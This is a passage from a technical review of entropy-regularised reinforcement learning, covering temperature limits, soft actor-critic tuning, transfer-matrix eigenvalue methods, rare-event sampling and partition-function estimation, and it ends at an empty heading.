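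Outside finite problems, the soft value can fail to approach the true optimum as β grows. Jhaveri and colleagues describe an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 only for exactly ½. A uniform reference picks exactly ½ with probability zero, so the average of exp(βr) is 1 and the soft value is 0 at every β, although the true optimum is 1. They call the best result achievable with a given reference reference-optimal. It equals the true optimum when the action set is finite and the reference gives every action positive probability.

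The policy may also fail to converge even when its value does. The soft Q-values have an error of order 1/β, and the Boltzmann policy multiplies them by β before exponentiating, so the error in the exponent need not shrink as the temperature falls. Jhaveri and colleagues remove this error by using two temperatures. The agent computes its Q-values at a temperature σ and acts at a higher temperature τ, and σ/τ goes to zero as both fall, for example with σ = τ². The policy then converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions in each state.

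This limit can differ from the usual one. In a test with three states, ordinary cooling settled on one of two equally good actions in the starting state, while the two-temperature method took both with equal probability. The theorem assumes that the reference keeps at least a fixed probability on the best actions as the temperature falls. This is easy to guarantee with finitely many actions but hard with continuous ones. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so a user can't work out from it which temperatures are low enough.

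### Temperature as the price of entropy

A designer who doesn't know the scale of the rewards can fix the amount of randomness and let β adjust. Haarnoja and colleagues do this in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate soft values and another to choose actions. They maximise the expected return subject to the condition that the policy's average entropy is at least some target H̄. The usual method for such problems adds the constraint to the objective with a price α, called a Lagrange multiplier:

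expected return + α (entropy − H̄).

For any fixed α, the best policy is the maximum-entropy policy at temperature α. This policy maximises expected return plus α × (entropy − H̄), where H̄ is the target entropy. The correct α makes that maximum as small as possible, and it equals 1/β. The algorithm therefore adjusts α in small steps that reduce α × (entropy − H̄), which raises the temperature when the policy's entropy is below H̄ and lowers it when the entropy is above H̄.

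Suppose the target entropy in the two-action example is 0.5. The policy must then take the better action 80% of the time, which requires β = log 4 = 1.39. If the rewards were 10 and 0, the algorithm would find β = 0.139 and the same policy. In the original units the temperature is 0.72, so if the target were slightly higher, the agent would lose 0.72 of expected reward per unit of extra entropy.

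The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual entropy target for continuous actions as minus the number of action dimensions. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it depends on the units of the action. A target of −1 per dimension corresponds to a uniform distribution over an interval of length 0.37, or to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is fairly precise if each action ranges from −1 to 1.

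The derivation needs a convexity that neural networks lack, and the algorithm takes a single step at each temperature instead of optimising fully. Even so, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the learned temperature worked well on every task in a simulated control set, with five training runs per task, and didn't need the task-by-task tuning that fixed temperatures had needed. A small four-legged robot also learned to walk with the method in about two hours. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the same update because the scale of the Q-values shifts as the policy improves. The entropy of its policies can't be computed, so it uses a lower bound instead.

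Automatic tuning changes the values that the value network has to learn, and the derivative of the Shannon value makes the size of the change easy to estimate. For a robot with six action dimensions at its target entropy, and γ = 0.99, the discounted total entropy is about −600. Raising the temperature by 0.01 therefore lowers every soft value by about 6, although neither the rewards nor the behaviour have changed. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, avoid this problem by training one network on rewards alone and another on future entropy, and combining them only when they update the policy. They also set the target for the entropy of a whole trajectory instead of a single step.

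The algorithm, with five runs per task, scored 12,542 on a simulated humanoid, against 10,829 for the method it extends and 9,336 for soft actor-critic. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because the entropy target was twenty times more negative on the humanoid and a two-legged walker than on the other six tasks. The theoretical argument proves only that a lower entropy target raises an upper limit on the return, which doesn't guarantee a higher return.

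Zhan and colleagues also object that the standard method demands the same entropy in every state. Haarnoja and colleagues designed it to constrain only the average, so that the agent can be random where the best action is unclear and precise where it is obvious. The temperature, however, is the same in every state. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) tests whether that matters, using a version of soft actor-critic that estimates both soft and ordinary Q-values and switches to the ordinary ones where the two disagree strongly. This helped in control tasks where the entropy term had been pushing the policy toward the wrong actions. The paper presents the method as a diagnostic tool, because measuring the disagreement in every state is unrealistic in high dimensions.

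### Kappen's delayed choice

In path-integral control the temperature λ is νR, the noise variance times the control weight. Kappen gives an example in which more noise changes the character of the best control. A particle must pass through one of two narrow slits, at x = +1 and x = −1, after a remaining time T. Without control, its position when it reaches the slits is Gaussian with variance νT, so ψ is the sum of two bell curves, one for each slit. Taking −λ log ψ gives the cost-to-go,

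J(x) = (R/T) [ ½x² − νT log( 2 cosh(x/νT) ) ] + constant,

and the best push is

u = (1/T) [ tanh(x/νT) − x ].

Near the middle, tanh(x/νT) is close to x/νT, so the push is about (x/T)(1/νT − 1). If νT is greater than 1, the push is towards the middle. If νT is less than 1, it is towards the nearer slit. For slits at ±a, the direction changes at νT = a².

Take ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5. Two time units before the slits, the best push is −0.13, back towards the centre. Half a unit before them, it is +0.52, towards the slit at +1. Without noise, the best push would be towards that slit at both times, with strengths 0.25 and 1. With noise, it makes sense to delay choosing a slit because random drift over the remaining time is as large as the distance to either one. Effort spent choosing early would probably be wasted, so the controller keeps both slits within reach.

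Kappen calls this symmetry breaking and argues that free energies typically have phase transitions. The expression in brackets is the free energy of a magnet in the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds to the average of all the others, with νT as the temperature. When νT falls below 1, its single minimum at x = 0 splits into two. A magnet moves to a minimum by itself, and with infinitely many spins its magnetisation appears abruptly at the critical temperature. But in the control problem x is just the particle's current position. For each x, the cost and the best push vary smoothly as νT passes through 1, even though the shape of the cost changes there.

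In any finite decision problem, the partition functions are finite sums of positive exponentials, so their logarithms have no kinks or jumps at any finite β. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that soft values are also differentiable in the reward at any positive temperature. Jumps appear at zero temperature, where the best action can switch as soon as one reward overtakes another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this lack of smoothness as a reason for adding the entropy term.

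The solution to a finite problem can still change very quickly with β. Suppose an agent sets N switches in turn, each up or down, and receives a reward of N only if all of them are right. Under a uniform reference the correct setting has probability 2⁻ᴺ, so its weight in Z is exp(N(β − log 2)). All the wrong settings together have a weight of almost 1. The agent therefore goes from rarely collecting the reward to nearly always collecting it around β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. With 10 switches, the probability of success rises from 28% at β = 0.6 to 74% at β = 0.8. With 100 switches, it rises from 0.009% to 99.998% over the same range. The soft value per switch has a true kink only when N is infinite. Even at moderate N, however, random samples from the reference rarely include the best trajectory, which makes Z hard to estimate.

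### How fast to cool

Many training schemes start at a high temperature so that the agent explores, then lower it. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), for example, keeps automatic temperature tuning but lowers the entropy target over time. Physicists have studied the similar problem of changing a system's temperature while wasting as little energy as possible, and *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni, 2026) applies their answer to reinforcement learning.

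When β changes at a finite speed, the agent's policy lags behind the one that is optimal for the current β, and the lag costs reward. If the change is slow, the total cost is approximately

∫ ζ(β) (dβ/dt)² dt,

where t is training time. The friction ζ is

ζ(β) = Σ E[ δrₖ δr₀ ].

Here δrₖ is the reward k steps into a run minus the average reward, and the sum runs over k from zero upwards. The friction ζ is high when rewards fluctuate widely and the fluctuations last for many steps. For a fixed start, end and duration, the cost is lowest when √ζ × dβ/dt stays constant. The temperature α = 1/β should therefore fall at a rate proportional to α²/√ζ, which means slower cooling where friction is higher. The integral of √ζ over β is the thermodynamic length of the path, and the lowest possible cost is the length squared divided by the duration.

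If an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, successive rewards are independent, and the friction is the variance of a single reward. The path from β = 0 to β = ∞ then has length π/2, so the agent can cool to zero temperature with finite dissipation. The best schedule spends half its time raising β from 0 to 1.76, where the agent takes the better action 85% of the time, and the other half raising β from there to infinity.

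The theory assumes that the policy stays close to the optimum throughout, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. Adamczyk and colleagues first tested it on a 7 × 7 grid with rewards in two opposite corners, gradually changing the reward weights instead of the temperature. Friction is highest along a ridge where the two corners are equally attractive. They call this ridge a phase transition, though the change must be smooth on a finite grid at positive temperature. The path derived from the theory goes around the ridge and loses less reward than a straight line across it.

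They tested cooling on one task, Humanoid-v5, in which a simulated human figure learns to walk. They estimated the friction from the latest 5,000 steps of experience and compared their rule with automatic tuning and two constant temperatures, with five runs each. Their rule outperformed automatic tuning, which cut the temperature quickly, made the policy almost deterministic and then had to raise the temperature again. The rule's temperature schedule also varied less from run to run.

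One task and five runs are weak evidence for a general rule, and Adamczyk and colleagues leave a wider comparison to future work. They chose the starting temperature of 0.2 as the best of five values on the same task. The update in their pseudocode also has an extra factor of 1/β that the rule in their text lacks, so it cools more slowly at low temperatures. It is unclear which version produced the results. Performance was similar for cooling speeds from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. Under the pseudocode's update, with a friction of 1, a million steps at the slowest speed would raise β from 5 to only about 5.02. Much of the gain may therefore come from not cooling too early, which a simpler schedule could also achieve.

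## What happens over very long horizons?

A walking robot's task has no natural end. Without discounting, its total reward usually grows or falls without limit as the horizon N gets longer, and so does its soft value. The soft value per step, however, approaches a constant, as does the free energy per magnet in a long row of magnets. Arriojas and colleagues compute this constant from a single matrix, using methods that physicists developed to study rare events. The same matrix gives the optimal policy.

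### The tilted matrix

The matrix is the transfer matrix over state–action pairs. Its entry for the move from pair z to pair z′ is P(z → z′) exp(βr(z)), where P(z → z′) is the probability of that move under the reference policy. Arriojas and colleagues call it the tilted matrix, P̃. Summing the entries of its Nth power for moves from z to every pair z′ gives the trajectory partition function Z_N(z).

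An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each extra step multiplies every eigenvector's contribution to Z_N by its own eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue eventually outgrows the others. Arriojas and colleagues write it as exp(−βθ). For large N,

Z_N(z) ≈ exp(−βθN) u(z),

where u is the left eigenvector of P̃ that belongs to this eigenvalue. (The columns of P̃ are starting points and the rows are destinations.) Taking logarithms gives the soft value,

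Q(z) ≈ −θN + (1/β) log u(z).

The quantity θ is therefore a free energy per step. The eigenvector gives the rest of the soft value, which depends on where the agent starts but not on how long it continues. The optimal policy chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to π0(a | s) u(s, a), because the term −θN is the same for every action and cancels.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue is unique and that u is positive, provided the reference policy can eventually get from any pair to any other and doesn't move through the pairs in a fixed cycle. A task that ends at a goal breaks the first condition, so Arriojas and colleagues return the agent to the start whenever it reaches the goal.

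### An agent in two rooms

Suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B and loses 1 for each step it starts in B. By default it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and changes rooms with probability 0.1. It can choose other probabilities, but then it incurs the KL penalty, with β = 1. The reward depends only on the room, so the matrix needs only one row and one column per room.

| | From A | From B |
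|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.9 | 0.037 |
| To B | 0.1 | 0.331 |

The second column is 0.1 and 0.9 multiplied by e⁻¹. The eigenvalues are 0.906 and 0.325, so θ = −log 0.906 = 0.098. The left eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.064). As a check, multiplying this vector by the first column gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.064 = 0.906, and multiplying it by the second gives 0.037 + 0.331 × 0.064 = 0.058, which equals 0.906 × 0.064.

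The optimal agent stays in room A with probability 0.9/0.906 = 99.3% and in room B with probability 0.331/0.906 = 36.5%, so it usually leaves B at once. It spends 1.1% of its time in B, which gives an average state cost of 0.011 per step. Adding the average KL penalty of 0.087 brings the total to 0.098 per step. The total would be 0.5 if the agent followed the default and log(1/0.9) = 0.105 if it never left A, so visiting B occasionally is slightly better than avoiding it completely.

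Over long horizons, starting in B instead of A lowers the soft value by about log(1/0.064) = 2.75, regardless of the exact number of steps. Over 100 steps, the soft values are about −9.68 from A and −12.43 from B. The approximation quickly becomes accurate here because its error is multiplied by about 0.325/0.906 = 0.36 with each step. The exact ratio of Z from B to Z from A is 0.368 for a horizon of one step, 0.101 for three steps and 0.064 for ten.

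The right eigenvector describes the end of the run. It gives the agent a 14.8% probability of being in B at the last position, compared with 1.1% in the middle of a long run. The last position carries no penalty, so the agent stops trying to avoid B as the end approaches. Arriojas and colleagues prove that, far from both ends, the probability of each state–action pair is the product of its entries in the two eigenvectors. This product matched the exact distribution in a test with 250 steps.

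### Conditioning on a rare event

If no reward is positive, exp(βr) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of surviving a step. In the example, room A is safe and room B kills 63% of its occupants at every step. Suppose a large crowd wanders by default, with no rewards or choices. Only about one in 16,000 of those who start in A will survive 100 steps. Away from the end of the run, survivors who are in A have a 99.3% chance of staying there at the next step, and those in B have a 36.5% chance of staying. The survivors move exactly as the optimal agent does.

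Arriojas and colleagues derive this result from Bayes' theorem. The probability of moving from z to z′, given that the process survives for a very long time, is

P̃(z → z′) u(z′) / [ exp(−βθ) u(z) ].

Physicists call this the generalised Doob transform. The entry u(z′) is larger for states from which long survival is more likely, so the transform shifts transition probabilities towards those states. The result is an ordinary Markov process that routinely produces histories that were rare under the original process, without conditioning. Rewards can also be positive, because subtracting the largest reward from every reward changes θ but not the policy.

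Large-deviation theory explains the size of the KL penalty. The default process spends half its time in B in the long run, and the probability that it spends only 1.1% of N steps there falls roughly as exp(−0.087N), where 0.087 is the optimal agent's KL penalty per step. For 1,000 steps the probability is about 10⁻³⁸. The penalty per step is therefore the rate at which the agent's behaviour would become improbable under the default as N grows. Each value of β corresponds to a different average reward. The eigenvalue at that β gives both the probability that the default process produces that average by chance and, through the Doob transform, the most likely way for it to happen. Physicists call the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, as a function of the tilt, the scaled cumulant generating function.

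### When the agent doesn't control the transitions

In the two-room calculation, the agent chooses its next room. If the environment determines the moves instead, the tilted matrix, its eigenvalue and its eigenvector stay the same, so the calculation still gives a value of −0.098 per step. But the agent's true value is −0.5 per step, because it cannot avoid spending half its time in B.

With random transitions, the method solves the unconstrained problem, in which the agent may also change the environment's transition probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. The Doob transform then alters those probabilities along with the policy. Arriojas and colleagues note that their method gives linear solutions for more general problems than the class Todorov identified. This is true because the method permits an ordinary list of actions, but with random transitions the generality depends on letting the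 agent change the environment's probabilities.

### Tests on grids

In the main test, an agent moved through a 9 × 9 maze with deterministic moves in four directions and a reward only at the goal. The trajectories had 10,000 steps, so there were too many to list, but the matrix has only four rows for each open cell. Arriojas and colleagues computed the mean energy per step from the two eigenvectors, and it agreed closely with simulations across a range of β. The agent wandered over much of the maze at small β, and its path narrowed to the shortest route as β grew.

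On an empty 10 × 10 grid, the difference between their soft Q-values and those from dynamic programming shrank as the trajectories got longer, and at 290 steps the two agreed almost perfectly. This confirms the approximation but doesn't show that the method is useful, since dynamic programming easily solves a grid of this size.

The eigenvalue and eigenvector can also come from experience, without knowledge of the matrix. Arriojas and colleagues call their rule u–θ learning. After seeing z followed by z′, the agent moves its estimate of u(z) a small way towards

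exp(βr(z)) u(z′) / exp(−βθ),

and its estimate of the eigenvalue exp(−βθ) a small way towards exp(βr(z)) u(z′)/u(z). Like Todorov's Z-learning, the rule learns optimal behaviour while the agent follows the reference policy, but it also estimates the free energy per step.

In a maze with β = 10 and trajectories of 1,000 steps, the estimate of θ, averaged over 32 runs, approached the exact value. Agents with larger β took longer to learn, probably because random wandering rarely produces the sequences that matter most to them.

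### From matrices to neural networks

A matrix with a row for every state–action pair is impractical for most tasks. *EVAL* replaces the eigenvector with a neural network and trains it by comparing u(z) with the right-hand side of the eigenvalue equation. Its θ has the opposite sign to that of Arriojas and colleagues, so in *EVAL* θ is a reward rate. The method works only in deterministic environments with discrete actions.

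The gap between the two largest eigenvalues measures how quickly the optimal process stops depending on its starting state. To behave well over the long run, a discounted agent must look further ahead than the time this takes. In a grid test at β = 15, soft Q-learning, a standard method with a discount factor, approached the return of *EVAL* as γ approached 1. Its pattern of movement changed markedly between γ = 0.87 and γ = 0.93, near the discount factor predicted from the gap. Raising γ further brought little improvement. A designer can therefore use the eigenvalues to estimate a suitable discount factor instead of finding one by trial and error.

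*EVAL* also includes a way to remove the KL penalty without raising β. The agent solves the problem, makes the solution its new reference policy, and solves again. In a deterministic environment, each round multiplies a trajectory's weight by exp(βR), so k rounds at β give the same policy as solving once at kβ. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the probability of the better action rises from 0.5 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 over three rounds. Solving in rounds avoids computing exponentials of very large numbers.

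On three small control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and driving a car out of a valley), both versions of *EVAL* generally earned more reward with less variation than soft Q-learning and a deep Q-network, averaged over twenty starting points. In a further test, agents trained to balance the pole for 5,000 steps, in episodes of at most 500, and then continued for up to 100,000 steps. The version with repeated references consistently reached 100,000, while soft Q-learning rarely came close. In one run, the pole stayed up for at least 10 billion steps. This is good evidence that the method learns a stable long-run policy, though balancing a pole on a cart is among the easiest tasks in the field.

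### Soft actor-critic without a discount

When transitions are random and the agent controls only its actions, the soft value still grows by a constant amount per step, but the eigenvalue of the tilted matrix doesn't give that constant. Let g be the constant, which equals −θ in a deterministic environment. The soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − g + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Subtracting g from every reward keeps the values finite without a discount factor. But the equation determines Q only up to an additive constant, so a neural network's estimates of Q can drift up or down indefinitely unless something fixes that constant.

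Two algorithms adapt soft actor-critic to this equation. Hisaki and Ono's *RVI-SAC* (2024) estimates g from a running average of the Q-values, which also stops the drift. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, by Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), estimates g from recent rewards and KL penalties, and stops the drift by subtracting the Q-value of one fixed state and action. Both papers prove that the usual update, which replaces the policy with the Boltzmann policy computed from its own Q-values, never lowers the soft reward per step.

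Falls are a problem for both methods because the theory assumes a process that never ends, so they treat a fall as a jump back to the start with a penalty. On a four-legged robot called Ant, Hisaki and Ono tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500, and every value except 10 reduced performance. Their algorithm instead adjusts the penalty to meet a target for how often the robot may fall, just as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature to meet an entropy target. Adamczyk and colleagues scale the penalty to the average reward in recent experience.

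Both teams ran their tests on six locomotion tasks with simulated robots. Over ten runs per task, Hisaki and Ono's algorithm matched or beat ordinary soft actor-critic with its best discount factor on every task except HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Soft actor-critic needed γ = 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, on Swimmer, but that setting did worse than the usual γ = 0.99 on the other tasks. The average-reward method did well on both kinds of task and has no discount factor to tune.

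Adamczyk and colleagues compared their algorithm with three earlier average-reward methods that have no entropy term, using 20 runs per task. Theirs learned fastest and reached the highest scores, while the earlier methods failed to learn a useful gait on some of the harder tasks, including Humanoid. Their algorithm still needed some tuning, with β set to 5 on four tasks and 20 on Swimmer and Humanoid. They left a comparison with Hisaki and Ono's algorithm to future work, so it is unclear which is better.

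More has been proved for problems small enough to store in a table. Akbaş and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning with average reward converges, with a mean squared error that falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The constants in this bound don't depend on the temperature, but the bound for the resulting policy grows with β². Because Q is determined only up to a constant, they measure error by the difference between the largest and smallest errors across state–action pairs. The proof relies on randomness in the environment instead of a discount factor. All state–action pairs must share some minimum probability of leading to the same next states. Deterministic environments normally don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the problems for which the eigenvalue method is exact.

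### Using reinforcement learning to find rare events

Physicists often want to see what a system does during rare events, such as when a glass rearranges itself much faster than normal. The time needed to see such an event in a simulation grows exponentially with the event's length. A random walk of 100 steps ends at its starting point about 8% of the time. It does so without ever going below that point, a path known as an excursion, about once in 640 attempts. A walk of 1,000 steps is an excursion about once in 20,000 attempts.

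Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, treat the search for a better simulation as entropy-regularised control. Each trajectory has a weight that is larger the closer it comes to the rare behaviour. The reward is the logarithm of the weight, the reference is the original dynamics, and β = 1. The optimal process then generates every trajectory in proportion to its original probability times its weight. The trajectory partition function, which assumes the agent can alter every transition, is the right one here because the physicist can change any probability in the simulation.

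A strict condition gives zero weight to every trajectory that breaks it, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Rose and colleagues therefore use a softer weight, exp(−sD), where D measures how badly a trajectory violates the condition. For walks that must return home, D is the square of the final distance from home. Their learning rule raises the probability of a transition when the reward that follows is higher than expected from that state. They estimate the expected reward with a learned value function, which reduces the noise in the updates.

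The average return of any process found this way is at most log Z by the Gibbs principle, so learning also gives a lower bound on the free energy. The bound is tight when the process is optimal. For very long trajectories, the best reward per step equals the scaled cumulant generating function. Rose and colleagues illustrate the finite case with excursions and the long-run case with a particle hopping around a ring. *Reinforcement learning of rare diffusive dynamics* (2021) extends the approach to particles that move continuously under random kicks. Its algorithm learns an extra force that makes the rare trajectories common while preserving their relative probabilities.

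Systems with many interacting parts are harder, because the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of parts. Gillman, Rose and Garrahan (2020), in *A Tensor Network Approach to Finite Markov Decision Processes*, applied tensor networks, a tool from quantum physics, and tested them on random-walk excursions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Tensor Networks*, Gillman, Rose and Garrahan (2022) used them to represent both the policy and the value function. For each site in a row, the network selects a small matrix according to that site's state, then multiplies all the matrices together. As in the transfer-matrix method, the computation grows in proportion to the number of sites. They trained on short rows first and used the results as the starting point for longer ones.

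The first example was the East model, a simple model of a glass in which a spin can flip only if its left-hand neighbour points up. The quantity of interest was the number of flips. For a ring of 50 spins, which has about 10¹⁵ arrangements, the learned free energy per step matched the result of a well-established numerical method for quantum systems, over a range of tilts.

That method doesn't apply directly to their second model, in which particles on a ring hop to empty neighbouring sites and move left nine times as often as right. Gillman and colleagues computed the statistics of the current around the ring, and for 14 sites their results closely matched an exact calculation. With 50 sites and 25 particles there are about 10¹⁴ arrangements, and no exact answer is available. The free energy changed smoothly as the ring grew from 14 to 50 sites, and part of the curve flattened, which is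 the expected sign of a phase transition in an infinite ring. Gillman and colleagues also compared the current in trajectories generated by the learned policy with the slope of the free-energy curve, since the two should be equal. Both numbers come from the same learned policies, so this comparison can reveal an inconsistency but is a weaker check than the exact results for 14 sites.

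## How is a partition function estimated when it cannot be summed?

The eigenvalue methods need a matrix small enough to store, and the transfer-matrix method needs trajectories that pass through shared states. Text generation, molecule design and most robot control meet neither condition. But Z is an average under the reference policy, so anyone who can run that policy can try to estimate Z by sampling. This is difficult because a few rare trajectories often account for nearly all of the average.

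### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose the reference policy earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, and β = 20. Then Z = 0.999 + 0.001 × e²⁰, or about 485,000, and the soft value is (1/20) log Z = 0.655. We can estimate it by drawing 100 actions from the reference policy, averaging exp(βr), taking the logarithm and dividing by β. In about 90% of attempts, no draw earns the reward, so every exponential equals 1 and the estimate is 0. If exactly one draw earns it, the estimate is 0.770, which is too high. Over many attempts, the estimates average about 0.07.

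The sampled average of the exponentials is an unbiased estimate of Z. The few attempts that find the reward overestimate Z by a factor of ten or more, and they exactly balance the many that miss it. Taking the logarithm shrinks those overestimates, so by Jensen's inequality the estimated soft value is too low on average. With many samples, the estimate of log Z is too low by about half the relative variance divided by the number of samples. The relative variance is the variance of exp(βr) divided by Z², which is 999 in this example. It takes about 100,000 samples to estimate Z to within 10%, which gives the soft value to within 0.005.

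| β | Soft value | Relative variance | Samples for 10% accuracy in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.314 | 914 | 91,000 |
| 20 | 0.655 | 999 | 100,000 |

The cost stops growing here because the best outcome has a probability of 0.001 and nothing rarer matters. In general the relative variance is Z(2β)/Z(β)² − 1, which in terms of soft values is

exp( 2β [ V(2β) − V(β) ] ) − 1.

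Sampling therefore requires many samples wherever the soft value is still rising with β. If returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the relative variance of a single-sample estimate is exp(β²σ²) − 1. With σ = 1, a relative standard error of 10% takes about 170 samples at β = 1 and 810,000 at β = 3. If the return is a sum of T independent rewards, σ² is proportional to T, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with T.

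### Sampling where the reward is

Importance sampling draws trajectories from some other distribution q and corrects for the change with a weight,

w(τ) = π0(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / q(τ).

The average of w under q is Z for any q that can produce every trajectory that contributes to Z. If q takes the rewarded action half the time in the example above, the weights are about 970,000 for a success and 2 for a failure, and 100 samples give Z to within 10%. That is a thousandth of the number of samples needed earlier.

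The best q is the Boltzmann distribution itself. Every trajectory then has the same weight, Z, so the estimate has zero variance and one sample is enough. In a deterministic environment, the optimal policy produces exactly this distribution. Finding that policy means solving the control problem first, but a nearly optimal policy is still useful as q. If q is the agent's own policy, the average of log w is β times the policy's score, which is lower than log Z by the KL divergence of q from the Boltzmann distribution. The ordinary way of scoring a policy is therefore importance sampling with one sample, and averaging more weights before taking the logarithm narrows the gap.

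Kappen tested the idea on a particle that drifts for two units of time and must end near zero. After one unit of time, it reaches a wall with two openings, one between −6 and −4 and the other between 6 and 8. The noise variance is 1 per unit of time and the temperature λ is 0.1. Plain sampling simulates uncontrolled particles and discards those that hit the wall. About three in 100,000 particles released at zero get through, and those still have to drift back to the target. With 100,000 trajectories, the errors in the estimated cost-to-go reached about 6 for some starting points, whereas the true cost-to-go from zero is about 1.9.

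Kappen then computed the optimal noiseless path through each opening and used these paths to guide the noisy particles, correcting for the guidance with importance weights. With a hundred trajectories per starting point, the maximum error was about 0.1. The guides were easy to find because there were only two routes. A problem with a vast number of routes needs another way to find a good q.

One way is to improve q in rounds. Lefebvre and Crevecoeur (2020), in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, identify a common design in policy-search methods that grew out of path-integral control. These methods run the current policy, weight the trajectories by how well they did, fit a new policy to the weighted trajectories, and repeat. Practitioners found that the policy's spread tends to vanish too early, which ends exploration. This is expected at high β, where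 a handful of trajectories carry almost all the weight and a policy fitted to them is narrow. To address this, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur derive the updates from an objective with an explicit entropy term, and the method also no longer requires the match between noise and control.

### A quantum free energy

The partition function of a quantum system in thermal equilibrium is a sum over paths. Each path is a random walk that returns to its starting point after β units of imaginary time, weighted by the exponential of minus the potential energy accumulated along the way. Ichmoukhamedov and Sels (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Path Integrals in Quantum Statistical Physics*, compute this sum in two steps. They first train a neural network to push the walk, minimising the expected potential plus a quadratic control cost. By the Gibbs principle, the result is an upper bound on the free energy.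 They then use the trained controller for importance sampling, which in principle gives the exact free energy however imperfect the controller is.

The main test was a chain of rotors, each turning on a circle and tending to line up with its neighbours. For three and five rotors, the upper bound and the sampled value both agreed with an exact calculation. A network trained on nine rotors also worked on chains of 15 and 25 without further training, and its bound stayed close to the sampled value. The gap between the bound and the sampled value measures how far the controller is from optimal, even when there is no exact answer to compare against.

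Running the network also takes time. On a laptop, the learned controller was only slightly faster at five rotors than a simple rule that pulls each walk back to its starting point. As the chain grew, the simple rule quickly got worse, while the time the learned controller needed barely changed. The comparison leaves out training time, which is reasonable if one network is used for many chain lengths. Identical particles that can swap places are harder to handle, and for fermions, such as electrons, the sum contains terms of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

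### Annealing, and the work of changing a system

Annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal described in 2001, moves samples gradually towards the Boltzmann distribution. It starts with many samples from the reference distribution, where β = 0. It then raises β by a small amount Δ and multiplies each sample's weight by exp(ΔR), where R is that sample's current return. Next, it moves each sample at random, using a rule that leaves the Boltzmann distribution at the new β unchanged. It repeats these steps until β reaches its target. The expected final weight equals Z exactly, even if the samples lag behind the changing distribution, though the lag adds variance.

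In the rare-reward example, raising β from 0 to 20 in twenty equal steps, and letting the copies settle fully after each one, cuts the relative variance from 999 to 1.7. Settling fully is the difficult part, because a copy that explores by small random moves finds an isolated reward no faster than plain sampling does. Annealing helps when intermediate outcomes lead towards the good ones, as in a magnet, where partly aligned arrangements lie between disorder and full alignment.

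Christopher Jarzynski had published the same identity in 1997 as a law of thermodynamics. Take a system at equilibrium, change its energies over time while it stays in contact with a heat bath, and record the work W that the change required. If the experiment is repeated many times,

average of exp(−βW) = exp(−βΔF),

where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the starting and final conditions. The change can be as fast and as violent as the experimenter likes. Jensen's inequality then implies that the average work is at least ΔF, which is a form of the second law.

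Suppose a system at temperature 1 has two states of equal energy, and we suddenly raise the energy of one by 1. Half the time the system is in that state and the change takes 1 unit of work; otherwise it takes none. The average of exp(−W) is 0.684, so ΔF = −log 0.684 = 0.380, the free energy already found for the single choice between rewards of 0 and −1. The average work is 0.5, and the excess of 0.120 is the KL divergence of a fair coin from the Boltzmann distribution. Raising the energy in two equal steps, and letting the system settle in between, reduces the average work to 0.439. A sudden change corresponds to plain sampling from the reference, a gradual change to annealing, and the excess work to the bias of a one-sample estimate of log Z. Blumenthal and colleagues add that steering a system towards the important trajectories reduces the fluctuations in work, and that the ideal steering,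 though usually unknown, is a target for practical algorithms.

### Learning the soft value by recursion

An agent that meets the same or similar states many times can store what it has learned about them. Soft Q-learning trains a neural network to predict Q(s, a). When the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, the program moves its prediction towards

r + (γ/β) log Σ π0(a′ | s′) exp(βQ(s′, a′)).

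The partition function sums over the actions available in one state, so it can be computed exactly when the list of actions is short. Chance enters only through the next state s′, and the soft Bellman equation takes a plain average over next states. A single observed transition therefore gives an unbiased target, given the current predictions, because the logarithm is never applied to a sampled average. The trajectory recursion does take the logarithm of an average over next states, and Todorov's Z-learning avoids this problem by storing the exponential of the value instead of the value itself.

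Once the agent has found a reward, the recursion can pass part of its value to every state that leads there, without a separate lucky run from each. The agent still has to find the reward once, because a recursion over visited states contains no information about states it has never reached.

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the sum becomes an integral that a program can't compute exactly. Soft actor-critic instead draws one action a′ from its second network, the actor, and replaces the log-sum in the target by

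Q(s′, a′) − (1/β) log π(a′ | s′).

Averaged over actions sampled from the actor π, the estimate Q − (1/β) log π falls short of the true log-sum by 1/β times the KL divergence between the actor and the Boltzmann policy for the current Q. If two actions have Q-values of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the log-sum is 1.313. An actor that picks the better action 80% of the time gives an average of 1.300, and one that picks each action half the time gives 1.193. The critic is learning a lower bound on a log partition function, and training the actor tightens the bound.

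### Planning with a simulator

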